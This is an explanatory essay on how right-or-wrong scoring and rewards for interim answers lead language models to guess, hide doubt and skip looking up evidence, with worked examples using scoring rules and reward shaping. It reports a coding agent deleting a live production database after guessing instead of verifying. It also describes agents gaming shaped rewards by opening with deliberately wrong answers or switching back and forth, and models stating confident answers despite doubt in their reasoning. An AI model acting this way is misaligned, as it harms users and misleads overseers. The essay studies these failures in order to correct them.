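# How rewarding early answers discourages honest doubt and evidence gathering

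## Answering now or finding out more: the basic choice

Anyone who answers questions under uncertainty has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. A language model makes this decision when it replies from memory instead of opening a document, as does a human forecaster when she posts a probability without reading further. The scoring method affects that decision. Some methods give credit for answers made before the evidence is in, and some give a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. A person competing for a prize, or a model trained to increase its reward, may then score higher by guessing, overstating confidence, or leaving useful evidence unread.

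The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerned one such answer. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at the full fare, the airline refused the refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02.

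In principle, an assistant in that position can answer, say that it does not know, or check the page one click away. *AM-Bench* (2026) lists similar options for agents that carry out tasks: seek information, ask the user, or proceed on an interpretation that may be wrong. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish whether the system had any doubt to express or could have read the page. These faults need different fixes, and distinguishing them requires some terms.

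### Rewards, policies and confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm makes the choices that led to high numbers more likely. The model learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action (reason further, run a search, give the answer) based on what has happened so far. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result of an attempt. An *interim reward* is given for something earlier, either a single step or an *interim answer*, which is an answer or forecast the model gives before it has finished gathering evidence. *Early commitment* means settling on an answer or plan while useful evidence is still available.

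Developers mostly train reasoning models with *verifiable rewards*. A program compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident correct answer, and an *abstention* (declining to answer) the same reward as an error. An abstention is usually "I don't know", though *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also counts replies that point out a fault in the question.

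*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. When a calibrated agent gives answers at 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Damani and colleagues used the 0-or-1 reward to train a small open model on questions about short passages, after removing some of the passages that the answers depended on. They then asked the model how confident it was. It got 63% of the questions right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average, as would be expected if it had claimed certainty every time.

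### Why the Brier score pays for honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a number. The most obvious rule rewards forecasters for overstating their confidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a weather forecaster whose score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. On average, she scores 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 if she reports those probabilities, but 0.7 if she says sun is certain.

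Under a *proper scoring rule* the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the probability they believe; the rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea in 1956. They also note a nuisance for readers: some authors write scores as rewards to maximise, others as penalties to minimise. Written as penalties, so that lower is better, the two best-known rules for a yes-or-no event are

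*Brier score:* (q − y)²

*Logarithmic score:* −ln q if the event happens, −ln(1 − q) if it does not

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The proof for the Brier score takes a few lines. Let the forecaster believe p and state q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

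p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's choice of q does not affect the term p(1 − p). The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report gives the lowest average penalty. For a forecaster whose belief is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60%, 0.33 for reporting 90%, and 0.40 for reporting certainty.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected penalty, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. It differs most from the Brier score at the extremes, where a wrong forecast made with certainty receives a penalty of 1 point under Brier and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

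Both results take the belief p as given, so they address what a forecaster reports, not how much effort she put into forming her belief. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that a forecaster who has extra information and uses it optimally gets a better expected score under a strictly proper rule. Whether the improvement justifies the effort of gathering the information is a separate calculation.

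### What one lookup is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two answers, A and B, and gives A a 60% chance of being right and B 40%. It can answer now or first make one lookup, such as a search, a test or a question to the user. The lookup has a 62.5% chance of favouring A, which would raise the agent's belief in A to 90%, and a 37.5% chance of favouring B, which would lower it to 10%. The agent's expected belief in A after the lookup is therefore 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6, the same as its current belief. The two must be equal, because an agent that expected evidence to change its belief on average should already have changed it.

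Suppose the agent earns one point if its final answer is right and nothing otherwise. If it answers now, it says A and its expected score is 0.6. If it looks first, it says A after favourable evidence and B after unfavourable evidence, and it is right 90% of the time in either case. The *value of a lookup* is the rise in expected score from gathering one more piece of evidence, before subtracting any penalty for looking. Here it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent should look whenever the penalty is less than 0.3.

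All of that 0.3 comes from cases where the lookup changes the agent's answer. When the lookup favours A, the agent gives the answer it would have given anyway. When it favours B, which happens 37.5% of the time, the agent switches from an answer with a 10% chance of being right to one with a 90% chance. The switch gains 0.8, so the average gain is 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes a general rule from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) and applies it to language-model agents that can ask a user questions. For each possible reply, the agent finds the expected value of its best action after that reply. It then averages these values over the replies and subtracts the value of its best action now. It should ask only if the result exceeds the penalty for asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a reply therefore has no value if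 it changes no belief, permission or action's value. Under right-or-wrong scoring, even a reply that changes the agent's belief can be worthless. If the lookup could only move the agent's confidence in A from 60% to either 65% or 55%, with equal chances, the agent would answer A in both cases and its expected score would still be 0.6.

The stakes matter as much as the agent's doubt. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. At 10 points, the lookup above is worth 3 points instead of 0.3, even though the agent is equally confident in both cases. They therefore argue against the common practice of having an agent ask whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level, because a level that suits the guessing game will be wrong for medical diagnosis.

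The same thing happened at full scale in April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent, stuck on a credential problem in a test environment, deleted cloud storage that turned out to hold the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The hosting company later restored the data. When asked to explain, the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". Models generate such text from patterns, as the article notes, so it is poor evidence of what went on inside the system. But checking what the storage held would have taken little effort compared with the possible loss.

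### Hiding doubt, failing to seek evidence, failing to revise

Suppose the agent in the example believes A at 60%. If it states A as plain fact, it is *hiding doubt*. If it honestly says "A, 60%" when it could have made a lookup for a 0.05 deduction from its reward, it is *failing to seek evidence*. A calibration check would not detect this, because the 60% is calibrated. If it makes the lookup, gets evidence for B, and still answers A, it is *failing to revise*. The lookup is valuable only because it can lead the agent to switch to B, so an agent that answers A regardless loses the 0.05 and still expects 0.6 from its answer.

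Tests of current models suggest that willingness to admit ignorance varies separately from knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In September it reported that this rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer and generally stronger GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, plots knowledge and abstention on separate axes and finds that two of three frontier models guess on almost every question they cannot get right. These rates are an imperfect measure of hidden doubt because they include wrong answers the model was sure of.

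*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) offers the most telling comparison on the failure to seek evidence. When given all the necessary information, the models solved 86–91% of database tasks and 64–88% of software tasks within three tries. When they had to decide whether to ask a person for missing information, the best scores were 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks. The drop came mostly from poor decisions about whether to ask or what to ask. The GPT models seldom asked and went straight to work.

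Counts of questions are weaker evidence. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a low rate is a fault only where a question would have been worth asking. It is harder to defend the agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) on that ground. Given vague instructions for system-administration tasks, they guessed at unclear targets instead of confirming them, and grew hardly more careful as the potential damage rose. The study concludes that capability, safe completion and restraint are distinct properties.

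A scoring scheme can cause one of the three failures without causing the others. Neyman's bad rule, applied to A and B, removes only the incentive for honesty. The agent always maximises its expected score by reporting certainty, so it expects 0.6 if it answers now and 0.9 if it looks first. Looking first still adds 0.3 to its expected score, and switching to B still improves it when the evidence favours B.

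Now suppose a Brier score applies only to the agent's first forecast. The agent does best to report its 60% confidence truthfully, but looking up the answer afterwards adds nothing to its score. A different scheme could discourage only revision. Suppose the evidence arrives without any effort by the agent, but the scheme deducts more than 0.8 for a changed answer. An agent that answered A and now believes in B at 90% will stay with A, because switching raises its expected score by only 0.8 before the deduction. It could still state its true confidence in both answers throughout.

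The failures do occur together in one important case, when the agent's belief is overconfident and not just its report. If the same agent starts out 95% sure of A when the correct probability is 60%, and the lookup is as reliable as before, evidence for B lowers its belief in A only to about 58%. It would answer A whatever it found, so it calculates that the lookup is worth nothing, although the value based on the correct probability is still 0.3. Dong and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this error because the model estimates its own probabilities before working out whether to ask.

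The remedies differ because the causes differ. Rewards for abstaining are meant to address hidden doubt, while information-gain rewards are meant to address the failure to look for evidence. Information-gain rewards give credit to a step when it makes the correct answer more probable or uncovers missing information.

### When answering early is right

If the lookup in the example costs 0.35, the agent should skip it, answer A, and say that it is 60% sure. Cost here includes delay. With a fee of 0.05 and a loss of 0.02 for every minute of waiting, the lookup is worth doing only if it takes less than twelve and a half minutes. Agents also err by searching too much, as the models in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* do.

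In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out when an agent should stop searching for a missing fact that may not be in the records at all. Their model sets a separate penalty for each period of delay, each search, each interruption of a person and each answer the person gives. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the fact is in the records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then succeeds with probability 0.4. The next search's chance of success drops to 0.33 after one failure, 0.25 after two and 0.17 after three, because every failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. Once the expected benefit of another search no longer outweighs its penalties, the agent in this model should stop searching and ask the person. It may do well to ask sooner if it has other work to do, since the person can answer in the meantime.

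## Why right-or-wrong marking makes guessing pay

Suppose the agent from the example, which gives answer A a 60% chance of being right, may also reply "I don't know". Right-or-wrong marking gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The agent therefore expects 0.6 points from answering A and 0 from abstaining. Even if it gave A only a 1% chance of being right, it would expect 0.01 points from answering, which is still more than it would get by abstaining.

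*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. It compares a model to a student who guesses on a hard exam question. A revised version with a new experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

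Let q(r) be the probability, as the agent sees it, that the marker will accept answer r. The expected score for r is 1 × q(r) + 0 × (1 − q(r)) = q(r), and the score for abstaining is 0. If there are n plausible answers and the marker will accept at least one of them, their probabilities add up to at least 1. At least one answer must then have a probability of 1/n or more, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

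This holds for any beliefs, however vague, as long as an acceptable answer exists. If none exists, guessing and abstaining both score 0. Even a slight chance that one exists therefore makes guessing the better choice.

Right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing even when the guess is very unlikely to be correct. A model that knows nothing about a person's date of birth has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing their birthday. Over a thousand such questions, it would on average get about three right and 997 wrong, and it would still outscore a model that admitted ignorance every time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that when the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's own birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

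Under right-or-wrong marking, an agent still has a reason to look things up. The lookup in the example raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.9 even if only the final answer counts. But the agent no longer has any reason to admit doubt when no lookup is available, or when the lookup has left it unsure.

### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

The proof matters in practice only if developers care about right-or-wrong scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations used in four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and it gave very little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower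 than a reply containing false statements.

The other nine were stricter. Two popular multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, have no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems, scores a faulty fix and an admission of uncertainty the same. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, reports calibration error beside its main accuracy score, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still have perfect calibration if it stated 0% confidence each time.

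The survey covers headline scores, a small part of all testing. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025, and another belongs to a much larger collection that includes questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". There is also a case for rewarding attempts in some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in writing new software. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, but a reader can't tell that a birthday is false just by looking at it.

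### Stating a confidence target in the question

An obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the deduction, a format they call an open rubric. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L points on average, so answering beats abstaining when p is above the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A deduction of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points gives 75%, and 9 points gives 90%.

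In the running example, the agent is 60% confident in A, so it should answer A under the 50% target and abstain under the 75% target. If it makes the lookup first, its confidence in the better answer rises to 90%, so it should answer under either target. The test designer can set the target to suit the stakes. To show how stakes differ, Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up meaning for an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

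A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much an unstated scoring rule can distort a ranking. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with one point off for each error, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers earned credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, which shows that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining.

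The *Nature* experiment tested whether a developer would have reason to adopt a simple check against hallucination. Four leading models of the time each answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With the marking rule left unstated, as is usual, the check lowered accuracy for all four. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%, although its score with one point deducted per error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected the check.

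When the questions stated the marking rule, the check improved the score at every deduction, including zero. The result at zero is little evidence about abstention, because there the researchers replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers. At deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better never answering. Telling a model the confidence target corrects the incentive, but the model still has to judge its own chances well. Training with the Brier score addresses poor judgment of those chances. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence target, so tests with unstated marking are closer to ordinary use.

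### Errors that arise before any marking

Incentives don't explain where the false answers originally come from. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and rewards its answers only later. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can produce errors even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof turns the model into a judge of whether a statement is valid. The judge accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and rejects all others. Its test is an even mix of valid statements from the training text's source and randomly chosen false ones, so each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the judge wrongly accepts one, the model must produce that statement with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test.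 A further step covers the valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects. The result is roughly

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging.

Two correction terms are small when false statements far outnumber valid ones and the model is calibrated. Calibration here refers to the probabilities the model gives to text, which can differ from the confidence it states to a user.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of those in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times. Later training could still remove these errors by teaching the model to abstain. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, though it would predict text poorly.

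The incentive argument is about why later training leaves so many of these errors in place. It describes the best strategy for an agent that wants a high score, but it doesn't show that a particular developer's training pushed a model towards that strategy. Showing that requires experiments on training. OpenAI says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but don't directly cause hallucinations.

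### What right-or-wrong rewards do in training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Since all the training problems had answers, that reply could never earn a reward.

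The researchers then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Before training, the models declined at most about a fifth of these on average. Afterwards, most of them almost never declined. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. In one altered problem about a run of consecutive integers, the first number was missing. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

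In a second round of training, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions. On these, "I don't know" earned 1 and any other reply earned 0. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined, first after the standard training and then after the mixed training.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
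| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. The other models' behaviour changed greatly after a small change in what earned a reward, which is good evidence that the reward was the cause.

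Still, the mixed training rewards recognising a faulty problem but not admitting doubt about a sound one. A model therefore maximises its expected reward by declining when the chance that the problem has no answer exceeds the chance that its own answer is right. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, since a hard problem can look like a faulty one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school-level word problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. All the answerable test sets were mathematical, so the 99% in the table does not show whether that model also began to decline factual questions that have answers.

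*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models and questions. It combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

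Two of the models had extra training to write out long reasoning before answering. They abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, and the decline extended to mathematics and science. Giving them more room to reason raised their accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. This comparison is indirect evidence about rewards, because both models had learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning.

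The Tülu 3 family of models allows a more direct test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most categories while the models learned from example replies and from human preferences, then fell when they trained on verifiable rewards. But on questions with missing details, the sharp drop came earlier, while the models were learning from examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few such questions. Right-or-wrong rewards are therefore only one cause of lost abstention.

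The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. They seem to have left doubt out of their answers rather than lacked it, although written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer. A system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) that described when to abstain also raised abstention, with no significant rise in needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix poor reasoning about uncertainty, but the result shows that the models could abstain more often than they did by default.

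### How often current models guess

Both training studies date from 2025 and used models that newer ones have since replaced. For the present state, the most useful source is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that the firm revised in October 2026. It defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

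The formula excludes correct answers, so a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a rate of 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%, and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November.

The firm's other figures show that this difference can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which together with its 11% rate implies that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore leads Carbon by nine points under right-or-wrong marking but trails it by eight when each wrong answer loses a point.

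A model with very little knowledge can have a low hallucination rate. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. Readers also can't compare this rate with other figures called hallucination rates. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the company changed it to 2% later that day. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model.

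The firm now counts hallucination in its headline ranking too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and a low hallucination rate makes up 5%. Even the 5% weight can discourage guessing. Suppose a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest. If it guesses on one more question, a wrong answer lowers its score by twice as much as a right answer raises it, so guessing raises its expected score only when its chance of being right is above two-thirds. Most of the other tests in the index still give no credit for admitting doubt.

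The spread from 4% to 59% among leading models shows that a model can have strong general ability without guessing whenever it lacks an answer. It does not show which training rewards produced the difference, because a developer could reach a low rate by penalising errors, adding unanswerable questions to the training, or changing the model's standing instructions.

It also matters whether the question allows a model to say it doesn't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented microbe names, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown. In the *Nature* experiment, the usual SimpleQA questions did not offer that option, and the same model answered about 44% of them incorrectly.

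## How pay for interim answers changes the value of looking further

When only the final answer counts, the lookup is worth 0.3. Interim rewards can reduce that value, and how much depends on seemingly minor details of the scheme, such as whether the agent can answer and look on the same turn.

In the following four cases, the agent is 60% confident in A, and the lookup would raise its chance of a right final answer to 90%. The lookup is free unless stated otherwise, so the scoring is the only reason to skip it.

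### Four ways to pay for an early answer

Suppose first that the agent answers twice and can make the lookup in between. The first answer carries weight w and the final one carries 1 − w. Without the lookup, the agent expects 0.6 from both answers and so 0.6 overall. With it, the agent expects

0.6w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.6 + 0.3(1 − w).

The value of the lookup falls to 0.3(1 − w). A free lookup is still worth making unless the first answer carries all the weight (w = 1), but a lookup with a fee of 0.2 is not worth making once w exceeds one-third.

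This scheme also rewards looking early. If the agent gives ten equally weighted answers, a lookup right after the first improves nine of them and is worth 0.27. The same lookup just before the last answer is worth 0.03.

In the second case, the agent must either answer or look on each turn, so a turn spent looking earns no interim mark. Looking first now scores 0.9(1 − w), against 0.6 for answering on both turns. Even if the lookup itself carries no penalty, looking first scores higher only if w is below one-third. If the lookup were certain to reveal the right answer, w would still have to be below 0.4.

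The third case involves delay. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply a reward by a discount factor g, between 0 and 1, for each step before it arrives. Answering now is worth 0.6, and answering after a one-step lookup is worth 0.9g, so when g is below two-thirds, answering now is worth more, even if the lookup has no penalty of its own. A factor of 0.99 hardly affects the reward over a single step, but over 41 steps it shrinks the reward to 66% of its original size, and a lookup that takes that long is worth slightly less than answering now.

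If each step instead carries a fixed charge c, a lookup of k steps is worthwhile as long as kc is below 0.3. That limit rises with the stakes, whereas the limit on g stays at two-thirds. A designer can also set the charge to match a real cost, such as a search fee.

In the fourth case, the agent is rewarded for changes in its score. It earns S₁, the score of its first answer, and then S₂ − S₁ for its second. These rewards add up to the final score, S₂, so the lookup is again worth 0.3 points on average. This is the difference between its 33.75% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, which gains a point, and its 3.75% chance of doing the reverse, which loses a point.

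The table gives the expected rewards with w = 0.5 and g = 0.6.

| Scheme | Answer without looking | Look first | Value of a free lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Both answers scored | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| No interim mark for a turn spent looking | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| Discount for delay | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 |
| Change in score | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

### Honest forecasts with less reason to look

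A proper scoring rule does not prevent this loss. Suppose the agent states a probability for A before and after the lookup, and each forecast gets a Brier score. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.24 before the lookup and 0.09 after it, whichever answer the evidence favours, so the lookup is worth 0.15 if only the final forecast counts.

If the first forecast has weight w and the final one has weight 1 − w, the agent still does best to state 60% at first, because multiplying a penalty by a fixed positive weight doesn't change which report minimizes it. The same argument applies to the final forecast, provided that the weights don't depend on the outcome. But the value of the lookup is now 0.15(1 − w). With equal weights it is 0.075, so an agent that would have paid a fee of 0.1 to look under final-only scoring now declines and honestly reports 60% twice.

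The loss occurs because the weight on the first forecast is taken from the weight on the final one. Adding a payment for the first forecast without reducing the final payment preserves the full 0.15. But an agent that must give up its interim payment to look further can still do better by not looking. In the right-or-wrong version, this happens when the added interim payment is worth more than half the final one.

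### Potential-based shaping and market scoring rules

The fourth case is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise get none until the end. The added rewards can teach the learner the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learning agent for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

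Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, written g above. Any policy that was best before this addition is still best after it, and no new policy becomes best.

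The proof is simplest without discounting, when γ is 1. If an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot affect. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

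The fourth case comes from setting the potential to the score of the agent's current answer. The first answer adds S₁ to the reward, and the second adds S₂ − S₁. When the attempt ends, the potential returns to zero, which subtracts S₂. The ordinary outcome reward adds S₂ at the end, which cancels that deduction.

If the designer rewards plain changes and applies a discount factor g to the second, the agent receives S₁ + g(S₂ − S₁) = (1 − g)S₁ + gS₂, which is the first case again with w = 1 − g. The factor γ in the formula prevents this distortion. But shaping only preserves the policy that was already best, so if discounting had made the lookup not worthwhile, shaping will not change that.

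Potential-based rewards can speed up learning without changing what the agent should learn. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the expected reward from each state under the best policy, and that using it would make learning easy. In practice, the designer has to estimate it.

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) used the same cancellation to pay a group of forecasters. Under Hanson's *market scoring rule*, anyone may replace the single current public forecast. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one.

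Suppose the public forecast for A starts at 50%. One person moves it to 60%, then another makes the lookup and moves it to 90%. With the logarithmic score written as a reward, if A is right, the first person receives ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and the second receives ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.41. If A is wrong, they lose 0.22 and 1.39. Either way, the total is the same as if one person had moved the forecast from 50% to 90%. The sponsor's total payment therefore depends only on the first and last forecasts, while each person is paid for their own change to the forecast.

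### Careless first reports and unpunished falls

The cancellation has a drawback when one agent makes all the reports. Under the Brier version, the agent's total reward depends only on its final forecast, so it could open with 1%, 60% or 99% and expect the same reward. This matters if someone acts on the first forecast, such as a doctor who starts treatment before the test results arrive. A small weight on the first forecast gives the agent a reason to report it accurately. With w = 0.1, overstating 60% as 90% lowers its expected reward by 0.009, and the lookup is still worth 0.135.

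In a market, a misleading first report can be profitable. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) studies traders who can report more than once under Hanson's logarithmic rule. A trader may give up some profit by making a false forecast, wait for others to act on it, and then earn more by correcting them.

Whether bluffing pays depends on how the traders' information is related. Buyers of a product may each know whether their own item broke, which is evidence about the quality of the materials. Once that quality is known, one buyer's experience doesn't help predict another's. Chen and colleagues proved that in such cases honest, immediate reporting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no trader would gain by departing. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium when traders hold independent pieces of information that jointly decide the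 outcome, as voters in an election do. Discounting payoffs over time reduces the opportunity to bluff, but it would also make a slow lookup less attractive.

The second drawback occurs if the designer rewards rises in score but does not penalize falls. The agent in the example can then answer A and switch to B. If A is right, it gets a point for its first answer, and if B is right, it gets a point for the switch. It is therefore certain to get a point without looking anything up, even though its final answer has only a 40% chance of being right.

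If the first answer earns nothing and only improvements earn points, the agent gains by deliberately starting with a bad answer. It expects 0.34 points if it honestly opens with A and then looks, but 0.9 if it opens with an answer it knows is wrong and then looks. If it can keep changing its answer, ten switches between A and B earn it five points whichever is right, much as the bicycle-riding agent earned rewards by circling.

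### AnytimeReasoner

These cases concern what an agent should do once it understands the reward. During training, interim rewards may also help a model learn a good policy. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, using reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their method, AnytimeReasoner, is meant to produce a model that can give a good answer whenever it is interrupted.

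The researchers measured the working in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. They cut it off at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens and had the model answer from what it had written up to each point. The reward was

P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄,

where rⱼ is the share of right answers at the j-th cut and Pⱼ is its weight. One version of the method used equal weights. Another used weights proportional to length, which come to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A third put all the weight on the last cut.

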